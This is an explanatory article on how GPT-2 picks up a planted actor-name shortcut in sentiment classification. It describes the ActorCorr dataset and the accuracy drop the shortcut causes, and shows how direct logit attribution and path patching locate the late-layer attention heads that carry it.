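# Tracing a Language Model's Intermediate Decisions to Input Tokens and Deactivating the Attention Heads Behind Shortcuts

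## Shortcuts, and how a transformer arrives at a label

Text classification is the task of giving a text one of a fixed set of labels. In sentiment classification, the text is often a film review, and the labels are positive and negative. Language models do this well, but part of their accuracy can come from features of the text that have nothing to do with sentiment. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) illustrates the problem with a review that names Morgan Freeman but is clearly negative, because its writer dozed off. If Freeman's name appeared mostly in positive reviews during training, a model may have learned to treat it as a sign of praise. The name would then pull the prediction towards "positive", regardless of the rest of the text.

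A shortcut is an input feature that correlates with a label in the training data but is not part of the task. The Freeman review is an anti-correlated example, meaning that its shortcut points to the wrong label. Such examples are rare in any test set that comes from the same source as the training data, so a model can rely on the actor's name and still score well. Its accuracy drops on text where the name and label no longer go together, such as reviews written after the actor has made a run of bad films. Researchers call this drop an out-of-distribution failure because the examples come from a different distribution than the training data.

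The loss can be large. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (2026) reports results on SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews, with a bias that tied capitalization to the label. A Llama model's clean accuracy fell from 93.2% with no bias to 49.0% at a shortcut ratio of 99%, about what guessing between two labels would give. A Gemma model's fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. A ratio of 99% is extreme, and most shortcuts in real data are presumably weaker. The weakness is not limited to old models, since both of these are much newer than GPT-2, the 2019 model on which Eshuijs and colleagues tested their method.

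Earlier work on shortcuts mostly looked for the words that affect a prediction. Eshuijs and colleagues studied how the model processes those words. They found attention heads that focus on the actor names and push the model towards a label before it has processed the whole review. Understanding this claim requires knowing a few parts of a transformer.

### Tokens, the residual stream and attention heads

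GPT-2 is a decoder transformer, a model that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, and GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. From then on, the model keeps one running vector per position, called the residual stream. In each layer, the attention heads add their outputs to this vector, and then the MLP, the feed-forward part of the layer, adds its own.

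*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) developed this description of a transformer. It treats the residual stream as a channel through which the layers communicate. The stream does no processing itself, and what one component writes into it stays there unless a later component removes it.

The MLP works on each position separately. It can change what the model stores at the position of "Freeman", but it cannot move information from there to the end of the review, where the model outputs its label. Only attention heads move information between positions, which is the main reason to look for shortcuts in the heads.

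A head at position $i$ writes the following vector:

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{VO}$$

In this formula, $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ as it enters the layer (after normalization, which the formula leaves out). The attention weight $a_{ij}$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much position $i$ takes from position $j$, and the weights for each $i$ add up to 1. The value-output matrix $W_{VO}$ determines what the head outputs for a given input vector. It is the product of two learned matrices, one that compresses $x_j$ into the head's smaller space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, and one that maps the result back to the full width of the residual stream. Many papers write $W_{OV}$ for the same product.

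A separate pair of matrices, for queries and keys, produces the attention weights by comparing the vector at $i$ with the vector at each $j$. As Elhage and colleagues stress, where a head reads from is therefore separable from what it writes. The separation is limited, which will matter for attribution, because the softmax function that turns the comparisons into weights normalizes over all positions the head can read. The weight on "Freeman" therefore also depends on the words around it. Once the weights are fixed, each position's share of the output depends only on the vector at that position.

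The condition $j \le i$ under the sum is the causal mask. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write it as a term added to the comparison scores, which rules out attention to future tokens. If the review lists its cast in the first sentence and mentions the dozing only in the last, the residual stream at "Freeman" can't contain anything about the dozing, in any layer. If the vector at that position already leans towards "positive", the model has made an intermediate decision, meaning that label information is present at a token position before the model could read the text that follows. In an encoder model such as BERT, where every position can attend to the whole text, the same finding would be ambiguous because the label information might come from later words.

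A layer has many heads, and their outputs add up. This is not obvious from the usual code, which joins the results of all heads into one long vector and multiplies that by a single output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut the output matrix into blocks, one per head. For two heads with results $r^1$ and $r^2$,

$$[\,r^1,\ r^2\,]\begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 \\ W_O^2 \end{bmatrix} = r^1 W_O^1 + r^2 W_O^2$$

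so multiplying the joined vector by the whole matrix gives the same result as letting each head use its own block and adding the outcomes. The final vector at the last position is then a plain sum of the embedding, every head's output and every MLP's output.

### The logit difference

To get from the final vector to a prediction, the model multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W$, which holds one vector per token in the vocabulary. The result is one score, or logit, for each token. With two label tokens A and B, what matters is the gap between their scores:

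$$LD(z) = z\,(W[A] - W[B])$$

This is the logit difference, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the probability the model gives to A to the probability it gives to B. In the prompt that Eshuijs and colleagues use, A stands for negative and B for positive, so a value above zero favours "negative" and a value below zero favours "positive". Freeman's name moves the model towards "positive", so its effect is a negative number.

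The formula is linear in $z$, and $z$ can be any vector of the right width. It can be the final residual stream, or it can be the output of one head. Take an invented model whose residual stream has two dimensions, with $W[A] - W[B] = (1, -2)$ and only three components:

| Component | What it adds at the last position | LD |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| Attention head | (−1, 1) | −3 |
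| MLP | (2, 0.5) | 1 |
| Sum (final vector) | (1.5, 1.5) | −1.5 |

The model answers "positive", and the head's contribution determines the sign. The head's output is also a sum over positions, so the same arithmetic works inside it. Suppose the head puts a weight of 0.8 on the name, which $W_{VO}$ turns into (−1.5, 1.5), and 0.2 on "dozed", which it turns into (1, −1). The name then contributes 0.8 × (−4.5) = −3.6 and "dozed" contributes 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which add up to the head's −3.

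*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form of both steps under the name direct logit attribution. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) applies the split by head and source position to single logits and adds up the terms over whole spans of a prompt, to compare how much two parts of the input contribute to the next token.

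For two reasons, the table does not show that the model would have scored 1.5 and answered "negative" without the head.

GPT-2 applies a normalization step called LayerNorm just before the unembedding. It divides the final vector by its standard deviation, which depends on all components at once. Eshuijs and colleagues leave LayerNorm out of their formulas. A common practice is to freeze the divisor at its value from the actual run, so that the components' contributions add up to the logit, apart from a constant. But removing a component would also change the divisor. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured the resulting error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The team subtracted each head's output from the final vector, recomputed the logit of the correct next token, and compared the change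 with the frozen-divisor estimate. The average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. The error was zero in a version of GPT-2 Small they had fine-tuned to run without LayerNorm.

That figure is for single logits. The error may well be smaller for a logit difference, because it scales with the combined score of all the other components, and subtracting one label's logit from the other's cancels much of that score. Even so, it is safer to use a head's LD to rank heads than to predict the effect of removing one.

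The other problem is that later components take the outputs of earlier ones as input. In the toy model the MLP comes after the head, so removing the head would change the MLP's input, and the MLP might not add (2, 0.5). *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a critical note, argues that the additive structure gives no guarantees about interventions, because adding or removing a vector at one layer changes every later contribution in non-linear ways. The note adds that any network's last activation is trivially a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with weight 1 on the last layer and 0 on the rest, so the existence of such a sum proves little. This seems right. The sum correctly describes what each component wrote directly into the final vector in one run, but finding out what would have happened without a given head requires an experiment.

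### Which tokens, and which components

The model's positive label for the Freeman review can be traced to the input or to the model's components. Token attribution methods trace it to the input, such as the name, by assigning each token a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. Mechanistic analysis looks for the components that carried the effect, such as a particular attention head, and the route the effect took through the model.

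Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers use perturbations, gradients and linear approximations to score both inputs and components. For example, one can rerun the model with a word deleted to score that word, or with a head's output overwritten to score that head.

Neither kind of answer is enough for dealing with a shortcut. Token attribution can show that the name mattered, but not what to change in the model. Its scores are also less reliable than they look. Ferrando and colleagues collect evidence that popular methods disagree with one another, respond too little to changes in the model, and have limited ability to do what is needed here, which is to detect spurious correlations that the user did not already know about.

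Attention weights link heads to tokens, but they don't reliably show which tokens affect the prediction. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review experiments in which researchers changed the attention pattern drastically and the prediction stayed the same, and others in which removing tokens with high attention often had little effect. One possible reason is that, in the formula for a head's output, the weight multiplies $x_j W_{VO}$. If that vector is short, or points in a direction that does not separate the two labels, a large weight does not change the label.

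Conversely, analysing components alone can show that a head pushes towards "positive", but not what the head responds to. A head that reacts to actors' names and one that reacts to "wonderful" may have the same logit difference on a given review, though only the first relies on a shortcut.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) describes one attempt to answer both questions in a single calculation. The method starts from the logit of the predicted token and passes credit backwards through heads and MLPs to the input embeddings, producing scores for components, routes and tokens. Unlike the simple split above, it also gives credit to whatever made a head attend where it did. However, components in the lowest layer received high credit on every prompt, including control prompts that did not contain the task, while credit to the heads known to perform the task fell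 sharply on those controls. A large contribution can therefore be a constant that has little to do with the behaviour being studied, and detecting this requires a comparison with matched control prompts.

Eshuijs and colleagues use a narrower method that alternates between the two questions. They first build a test set with a known shortcut by controlling which actors' names appear in which reviews. They then compare inputs that differ only in the name to find the heads that push towards a label because of it. Head-based Token Attribution splits the output of those heads into one score per token, and they check whether the highest scores fall on the names. Finally, they deactivate the heads and measure both the accuracy on ordinary reviews and how far a change of name still moves the prediction. Both measurements are necessary because a head that reacts to names may also carry legitimate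 evidence about sentiment, which is lost when the head is deactivated.

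## Building a test in which the shortcut is known

Eshuijs and colleagues begin by deliberately teaching a model a shortcut. They want to find shortcuts that nobody planted, but they can't grade a method for finding them on a model whose shortcuts are unknown. For example, in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four attribution methods to one prediction of a BERT sentiment classifier. One method gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model had tied the name to a label could not tell whether the sentence supported the suspicion, or which method to believe.

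The same problem makes repairs hard to judge. Deactivating a few heads may change the labels the model gives some reviews. If it is unclear whether the old labels came from a shortcut, the change could be an improvement or damage. With a planted shortcut, the experimenter knows which tokens are at fault and which label they favor, and can write test reviews where that label is wrong.

Planting a correlation does not guarantee that the model will use it, as *AttributionLab* (2023) points out about synthetic tests in general. The rest of the text may be enough to predict the label, so the test is usable only if a measurement shows that the model took the shortcut.

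### Where the shortcut can come from

Some datasets already contain shortcuts. IMDB is a large collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, and some of the reviews include a score such as "8/10". Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, trained BERT on 5,000 IMDB reviews and edited the scores in 100 test reviews. Removing the score flipped 9% of the predictions. Subtracting the score from ten flipped 34%, and changing it to 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones flipped 38%.

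This is good evidence that models pick up shortcuts on their own, but it makes a poor benchmark. A score of 8/10 does reveal the writer's opinion, so it counts as a shortcut only if the task is to infer sentiment from the free text, as Pezeshkpour and colleagues assume. The experimenter also can't control how common the scores are or how closely they correlate with the labels.

Names can also be natural shortcuts. *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (2024) gives the example of "Nolan" in IMDB, a rare token that appears in positive reviews more often than chance would predict. Such counts are easy to compute, but they describe only the data, so they can't show whether a particular model relies on the name.

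Researchers can control a natural correlation by editing the training data and retraining the model. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes this for Tülu 3, a language model that tends to write "i hope it is correct" when it answers two-part maths problems. Models whose fine-tuning data never contained the phrase never produced it, so the habit did not come from pretraining. How often models wrote the phrase also changed with the number of training examples with and without it. This is convincing evidence about the cause, but someone had to notice the phrase before the experiment could be designed.

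Artificial tokens give the most control. Bastings and colleagues used tokens such as "#0" and "#1", which never occur in the original data and so have no counterexamples there. As part of a longer protocol for grading attribution methods, they checked whether models relied on these tokens. Models trained with the tokens scored close to 100% on test texts whose labels depended on the tokens alone, while models trained on the unmodified data scored 50%, so the models trained with the tokens almost certainly relied on them.

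Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* that many planted shortcuts are unrealistically explicit and easy to detect. Studying attention heads raises a further concern, because the model may process a token that means only "label 1" more simply than a name that appeared in thousands of other texts during training.

A middle course is to leave real reviews as they are and choose which ones go into the training set. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) describes a set of Amazon reviews filtered so that every review with the word "book" was positive and every review with "movie" was negative. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), the training set consists of restaurant reviews, positive ones that mention ambiance and negative ones that don't. Another 4,279 reviews that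 break this pattern serve as test cases.

Filtering keeps every sentence natural, but the reviews that break the pattern are different texts from those that fit it, so accuracy may fall partly because they are harder. Ambiance is also difficult to link to particular tokens, which makes token attribution hard to grade, and it may not be easy for a model to learn. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports an experiment with the same correlation in Llama 3 8B Instruct, where the researchers added concept tags to the reviews to make the correlation easier to learn.

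The remaining option is to put ordinary words into real reviews. Zhou and colleagues removed "honestly" from a set of Yelp reviews, then reinserted it with a probability that rose from zero for one-star reviews to 100% for five-star reviews. BERT's accuracy was 63.4% on test reviews with the same pattern and 36.4% on reviews with the pattern reversed. The drop varied a lot among newer models. On macro F1, a score that weights all classes equally, Llama2-13b fell from 0.723 to 0.161, while the smaller Llama2-7b fell only from 0.514 to 0.472.

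An actor's name suits the purposes of Eshuijs and colleagues even better than "honestly". They know which tokens it occupies, and they can swap it for another name without changing the rest of the sentence. Real reviews are full of names, so one more does not stand out. Names do give them somewhat less control, because famous ones appeared in GPT-2's pretraining data and the model may already associate them with praise or ridicule.

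### ActorCorr, step by step

Eshuijs and colleagues built their dataset, ActorCorr, from IMDB reviews. They used a named entity recognition tagger, a program that marks names in text, to find the actors in each review, then turned the review into a template with a slot where the name was. An invented example is "[ACTOR] sleepwalks through the whole film. He should have stayed at home." Any name can fill the slot if its gender matches pronouns such as "he" in the review.

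They also shorten each review to a two-sentence window around the detected name. This makes the texts easier to analyse, but it probably also strengthens the shortcut, because it removes most of the other evidence about the writer's opinion.

Each model has two shortcut actors, a "Good" actor whose name appears in positive training reviews and a "Bad" actor whose name appears in negative ones. The choice of actors is arbitrary. Only a small fraction of the 24,862 training reviews contains either name, so it does not matter that many reviews mention no actor. Another 2,190 reviews are used for validation.

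The test set includes only reviews with a usable slot, about 10,000 depending on the gender of the shortcut actors. Each review appears in three versions, one with the original name, one with the Good actor's name and one with the Bad actor's name, for about 30,000 test inputs. Positive and negative reviews are equally common in all parts of the dataset. Because the three versions differ only in the name, any difference in accuracy between them must come from the name.

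Eshuijs and colleagues use GPT-2 as a classifier by wrapping each review in a fixed prompt. The prompt opens with the instruction "Classify the sentiment of the movie review", followed by the review between triple quotation marks, the label options "A: negative" and "B: positive", and finally "LABEL:". They use only the logit difference at the prompt's last position.

The order of the prompt matters when searching for intermediate decisions. The actor's name comes after the instruction but before the label options, so under the causal mask, the vector at the name's position can draw on the instruction but not on the options. If that vector already favours "A" or "B", the model must have learned in training what the letters stand for, which is possible because the prompt always assigns them in the same way.

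### Measuring how much the model relies on the name

The main results are averages over four trained models, two with male actors and two with female actors. Shortcuts appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test reviews | Good actor | Original name | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.78 | 84.09 | 54.30 |
| Negative | 33.43 | 69.91 | 87.41 |

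The models are right 77% of the time with the original names, but only a third of the time when a negative review contains the Good actor's name. The name therefore outweighs the text in many reviews that the models would otherwise get right.

Accuracy rises when the substituted name agrees with the label and falls when it disagrees, which suggests that the models use the names as evidence. If the swap itself had confused the models, accuracy should have fallen in both cases.

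Eshuijs and colleagues summarize the damage in one number, the Anti-Correlated Accuracy Change (ACAC):

$$\text{ACAC} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c \in \{\text{Pos},\,\text{Neg}\}} \left[\text{Acc}(X^{c}_{og}) - \text{Acc}(X^{c}_{ac})\right]$$

Here $X^{c}_{og}$ is the set of test reviews of class $c$ with their original names, and $X^{c}_{ac}$ is the same set with the anti-correlated name, which is the Bad actor for positive reviews and the Good actor for negative ones. From the table,

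$$\text{ACAC} = \frac{(84.09 - 54.30) + (69.91 - 33.43)}{2} = \frac{29.79 + 36.48}{2} \approx 33.14$$

so the wrong name costs about 33 percentage points of accuracy.

ACAC leaves out the accuracy that a shortcut adds when it points to the right label. In the table, the Good actor adds 12.69 points on positive reviews and the Bad actor adds 17.50 on negative ones, an average of about 15. The total difference in accuracy between a helpful and a misleading name is therefore about 48 points. Zhou and colleagues measure this kind of difference by comparing a test set that follows the training pattern with one that reverses it.

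The omission matters when judging a repair, because a repair that completely removed the influence of the names would bring ACAC to zero and also remove those 15 points. On a test set where the names still agree with the labels, the repaired model would look worse than the original, even though it had lost only the shortcut.

A low ACAC doesn't always indicate a good model either. A model that answers "positive" to everything has an ACAC of zero, because changing the names never alters its answers. Since accuracy can't fall below zero, the worst possible ACAC for a model that is right on 77% of the original reviews is 77. Comparing two models' ACAC is therefore fair only if their ordinary accuracy is similar.

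The average over the two classes can also hide a difference between them. In the table, accuracy falls more for negative reviews than for positive ones. The accuracy of the worst group, a common measure in work on image models, would show this difference.

Finally, accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses from one label to the other. A name that moves a review from 95% "negative" to 60% "negative" does not affect ACAC. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, avoided this problem in image models by counting the test images for which a planted pattern raised the probability of its class by more than one divided by the number of classes, or 0.1 for ten classes. The same rule would not help with two labels, because any rise of more than 0.5 also flips the prediction. The logit difference is a better choice here because it changes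 with every shift in the prediction.

### How often, and how reliably, the name goes with the label

A planted shortcut's frequency is the share of training reviews that contain it. Its purity is the share of those reviews that have the label it is supposed to indicate. If an actor's name is meant to indicate a positive label and 45 of the 50 reviews containing it are positive, its purity is 90%, whether the dataset has a thousand reviews or a million.

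Many tests with planted shortcuts use high frequencies. Bastings and colleagues added synthetic examples equal to 20% of the original data. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares settings of 10% and 90%, for instance with an irrelevant date in most of the answers marked as correct. Eshuijs and colleagues criticize earlier work for covering only extreme cases, and they used much lower frequencies.

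A frequency of 0.1%, about 25 of the 24,862 reviews, already had a significant effect. At 1%, or about 250 reviews, the model relied almost entirely on the names and misclassified practically all anti-correlated reviews. This steep rise makes it unlikely that the effect comes mainly from what GPT-2 associated with the actors before training.

A network may learn a shortcut from even fewer than 25 examples. Yang and colleagues found that one to three images with a planted pattern, in training sets of 50,000 or more, could be enough for a network to learn the correlation. Noise spread over the whole image was generally easier to learn than a small mark. Accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed. These results do not apply directly to names in text, but they suggest that a shortcut's rarity alone does little to keep a network from learning it.

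Eshuijs and colleagues varied purity separately, with each actor in 0.1% of the training reviews. At 80% purity (roughly 20 reviews with the expected label and 5 with the other), accuracy on anti-correlated reviews still fell by 4 points, which they call substantial. The drop is small compared with the 33 points in the table, but those models saw only pure shortcuts, and probably more examples per actor. Real actors are more like the impure case, since few appear only in films that people like.

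Zhou and colleagues also vary the strength of their shortcuts, using a factor $\lambda$ that multiplies every probability of inserting "honestly". At $\lambda = 0.6$, a five-star review gets the word 60% of the time instead of always, and a one-star review still never gets it. All the probabilities shrink in proportion, so the mix of ratings among the reviews that contain "honestly" stays the same. For this shortcut, $\lambda$ changes the frequency but not the equivalent of purity. The gap between their two test sets narrowed in most cases as $\lambda$ fell, which is consistent with the effect of frequency in ActorCorr, but varying $\lambda$ does not test the effect of impurity.

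For their remaining experiments, Eshuijs and colleagues use a purity of 100% and report a frequency of 0.03%, or 72 reviews. The 0.03% is almost certainly a mistake for 0.3%, the frequency they give for their accuracy table, since 72 of 24,862 reviews is 0.29% and 0.03% would be only 7 or 8 reviews.

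## Finding the attention heads that push towards a label

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and any of them could carry the effect of an actor's name to the end of the prompt, where the model outputs its label. Direct logit attribution narrows the candidates by scoring each head's output in a single run. Path patching changes the name in the review and measures how much of the effect passes through each component separately.

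### Scoring each head's output

Direct logit attribution takes one forward pass. For each head $h$ in layer $l$, the method stores the vector $a_T^{l,h}$ that the head adds to the residual stream at the last position $T$, and computes its logit difference $LD(a_T^{l,h})$. This gives 144 numbers, one per head. As before, numbers above zero favour "negative" and those below zero favour "positive".

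This is fast and needs no second version of the review, but the score covers everything the head responds to. A head that favours "A" on every input would rank near the top even if the name had no effect on it.

Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, shows how common such background effects can be. In the study, the reasoning model Qwen3-14B reads hospital discharge summaries and picks diagnosis codes from a list of 5,651. Saha Roy scored each of the model's 1,600 heads by the effect of removing it, both where the model chose a code and at points in ordinary prose, with a random letter as the target. Even in the prose, where the model had nothing to choose, 309 heads counted as favouring the target and 282 as opposing it. Saha Roy therefore ranks heads by their score at a real choice minus their score in prose.

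A low score does not prove that a head is unimportant, either. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, found heads in GPT-2 and Pythia that respond to a particular context by activating an MLP neuron in a later layer, which raises the score of one token. One such head activates the neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as" but not in "such as". A head that worked this way for the label "A" could have a logit difference near zero because its effect would be counted as the MLP's.

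### Path patching

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to find out how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Eshuijs and colleagues apply it to ActorCorr. The procedure takes three forward passes:

1. Run the model on a review that contains the Bad actor's name, and record the logit difference. The literature calls this the clean run, although here it is the one with the shortcut.
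2. Run the model on the same review with a neutral name, and store what every head and MLP outputs.
3. Run the model on the Bad actor's version again, but replace one component's output with the stored one. The replacement may affect only a chosen destination, which in the first round is the model's output.

The component's effect is the logit difference from the first pass minus that from the third. If the replacement goes straight into the final vector $x_T$, and the LayerNorm divisor stays fixed, all the other components cancel out. With $\tilde a$ for a head's output under the neutral name,

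$$LD(x_T) - LD(x_T - a + \tilde a) = LD(a) - LD(\tilde a)$$

so in this simple case path patching gives the head's direct logit attribution with one name minus its attribution with the other. Suppose that one head scores 2.0 with the Bad actor and 1.9 with a neutral name, while another scores 1.5 and 0.1. (These numbers are invented.) Direct logit attribution ranks the 2.0 head higher, but its patching effect is only 0.1, against 1.4 for the other. The subtraction removes whatever the head would have written anyway.

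The equation does not cover every case, because Wang and colleagues count a path as "direct" even if it passes through later MLPs, as long as it does not pass through other heads. Their version of path patching can therefore also detect a head that acts through an MLP neuron.

Path patching restricts which downstream components receive the replaced activation, whereas in ordinary activation patching the replacement affects everything downstream. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) compare a case where component A affects the output only through component B with one where A acts directly and B merely amplifies or dampens the signal. Path patching can distinguish these two cases, unlike ordinary patching.

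After the first round, the procedure repeats with the newly found heads as the destination. To find what these heads depend on, one replaces an earlier component's output only where it enters their values, the vectors that determine what they pass on. One can do the same for their keys, which help determine where they attend. In both cases, one still measures the change in the final logit difference.

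### Choosing the replacement name

The neutral name must have as many tokens as the shortcut name. If it were one token longer, every later word would move one position to the right, so a stored output for position 30 would belong to a different word and the two sets of attention weights would not line up. This rules out putting back the review's original name. Eshuijs and colleagues instead draw random names from a large set of common first and last names, matching the shortcut name's token length and gender.

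Another way to remove the name is to add random noise to its embedding, which doesn't change the prompt's length. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with swapping in a similar word and got different results. When they looked for the MLPs behind factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise. On the Mary and John task, the two methods identified different heads, and noise made one head that helps the model appear to harm it. They suspect that noise breaks the model's normal processing because it produces inputs unlike anything the model was trained on. They recommend swapping words, and measuring logit differences rather than probabilities, which can miss components that work against the answer.

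Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching traces only what differs between the two inputs, so a swap won't reveal a head that does the same work whichever actor appears, such as one that helps the model recognize that it should answer with a letter. *APP* (2025) gives the example of heads that always attend to the preceding token. Their attention pattern is the same on both inputs, yet a task may depend on them. Missing such heads is acceptable when looking for a shortcut, but the heads found this way don't fully explain how GPT-2 classifies reviews.

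Ranking heads one at a time also ignores how they work together. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on two tests of gender bias, heads chosen jointly as a set had more influence on the model than the heads with the highest individual scores. Individual ranking is therefore a reasonable way to find candidates, but it may not find the best set of a given size.

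### What GPT-2 does with the actor's name

In their main experiment, Eshuijs and colleagues ran path patching on one trained model, using 200 positive reviews that contained the Bad actor's name. Head 11.2 (layer 11, head 2, counting from zero) had the largest direct effect on the logit difference, followed by 10.10 and 10.6. They call these three heads Label Heads because their output directly changes the predicted label. None of the MLPs had a significant direct effect.

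Head 11.2 attended more to the Bad actor's name than to random names, and its output also had a larger logit difference than with random names. These two observations are related. If the vector at the name pushes towards "negative", giving it more weight raises the logit difference of the head's output even if nothing else changes.

In the second round, they patched earlier components through the Label Heads' values. The MLPs mattered most, especially the one in the first layer, though many later ones had a similar kind of effect. Patching through the keys gave nearly the same results. One attention head in the first layer also stood out, but its effect was much smaller than that of the MLP in the same layer.

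In a positive review where the Bad actor is Adam Sandler, one of the four actors used, the MLPs add features specific to his name to the residual stream at the name's position. The features stay there until the late layers because MLPs can't move information between positions. At the end of the prompt, after "LABEL:", head 11.2 attends to the name. Its value-output matrix turns the stored vector into one that favours "A", and the head adds this to the final vector, where it competes with contributions from the rest of the review.

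The evidence for the last step is better than for the first. Eshuijs and colleagues interpret the MLPs as retrieving knowledge about the actor, based on earlier work on how models recall facts. But Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP strongly influences GPT-2's output whatever the task, and Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could do the Mary and John task without any single MLP except the first. The first MLP may therefore do something much more basic than retrieving knowledge, such as turning each token into a form that later layers can use. Replacing its output at the name would then mostly make the later layers treat the name as a different one. In that case, the association with "negative" could come from the later MLPs or from the Label Heads' own matrices, and the patching results don't show which.

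### Is the decision premature?

The Label Heads act late, at the last position and in the last two layers, where information from the whole review is available. How much head 11.2 attends to the name depends in part on the query vector at the last position, which can reflect every word of the review. Eshuijs and colleagues are therefore only partly right to describe the model as making "premature decisions" that bypass the context.

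The information at the name is early because the causal mask keeps later words out of it. Consider two invented reviews, one beginning "Adam Sandler carries this film" and the other "Adam Sandler ruins this film". The vector at "Sandler" is the same in both, in every layer. If a Label Head's value-output matrix turns that vector into a push towards "negative", it does so in both reviews. In that sense, the model has made an intermediate decision at the name.

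Despite what the term may suggest, the outcome is not settled. In the model used to check the circuit, 63.5% of positive reviews with the Bad actor's name still got the right label, so the text often outweighed the name. Even when the name outweighs the text, the model may well still process the context. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) describes a similar case, in which models complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". The negation weakens their preference for this wrong answer but doesn't reverse it, which suggests that a correct mechanism was active but a stronger one outweighed it.

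One could test how much the model has decided by cutting the prompt off right after the name and forcing it to give a label. Saha Roy did something similar with diagnosis codes, whose first letter indicates a chapter, meaning a broad clinical area. For 36% of the chapter choices, the model named the right chapter when forced to answer early, a median of 7 tokens before it would have written the letter. The heads that made these early answers possible were largely different from those that carried the choice at the letter itself, with none shared among the top eight of each group. Saha Roy then disabled the top 16 early heads over the tokens leading up to that point. With the original continuation left in place, this reduced the model's preference for the letter by only 23% as much as it reduced the preference in the forced answer. The model therefore doesn't always rely later on label information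 that can be extracted early.

The word "early" also fits some heads. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that when Gemma-3-27B writes a rhyming couplet, it has a plan for the rhyme at the line break, before it has written the second line. Replacing the outputs of five heads at that position reproduced about three-quarters of the effect of replacing the whole residual stream there. The test used only five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each. Still, those heads write their information into an early position, while GPT-2's Label Heads write theirs at the very end.

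### How much of the shortcut the circuit explains

A circuit is a part of the model sufficient to produce a particular behaviour. Eshuijs and colleagues propose that the shortcut circuit consists of the first MLP and the Label Heads. To test this, they gave each test review a random name. They then patched in the activations that the Bad actor's name had produced, but only along the paths from the first MLP to the Label Heads and from those heads to the output. If the circuit carried the whole effect, the model should have behaved as if the Bad actor were in the review. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the change from the random-name accuracy in brackets.

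| Name in the review | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Random name | 83.1 | 72.2 |
| Bad actor | 63.5 (−19.5) | 88.8 (+16.6) |
| Random name, circuit patched | 72.1 (−11.0) | 83.6 (+11.4) |

They calculate that the circuit reproduced 57% of the accuracy loss on positive reviews and 69% of the gain on negative ones. This is a substantial share for so few components, but it leaves 43% of the loss and 31% of the gain unexplained. The later MLPs are an obvious candidate for some of the rest, since they mattered in the second round and are not part of the circuit.

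The search tested whether replacing a component weakens the shortcut, which is evidence that the component is necessary. The faithfulness test works in the opposite direction, checking whether the circuit alone can create the shortcut's effect, and so gives evidence that the circuit is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other, so the test adds to the search. Eshuijs and colleagues do not report what happens when they patch in the same number of randomly chosen heads, which would be a useful control.

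Even a much higher score would not prove that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that reached 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference on the Mary and John task. They then removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, because a complete circuit should still behave like the model after this change. The two behaved alike for most sets of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets where the gap between them was 87% of the original logit difference. The model therefore had ways of doing the task that the circuit lacked. Eshuijs and colleagues did not run this test on their circuit.

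### Other trained models and rarer shortcuts

In an appendix, Eshuijs and colleagues repeat the search with other actors and shortcut frequencies. These are the three leading heads in some of those runs:

| Shortcut name | Test reviews | Share of training reviews | Leading heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Sandler (Bad) | Positive | 1% | 10.10, 11.4, 11.6 |
| Adam Sandler (Bad) | Positive | 0.3% | 10.0, 10.10, 11.6 |
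| Adam Sandler (Bad) | Positive | 0.1% | 10.0, 11.4, 11.6 |
| Kristen Stewart (Bad) | Positive | 0.3% | 10.6, 11.1, 11.2 |
| Nicolas Cage (Bad) | Positive | 0.3% | 10.0, 10.6, 11.2 |
| Megan Fox (Bad) | Positive | 0.3% | 9.8, 11.2, 11.3 |
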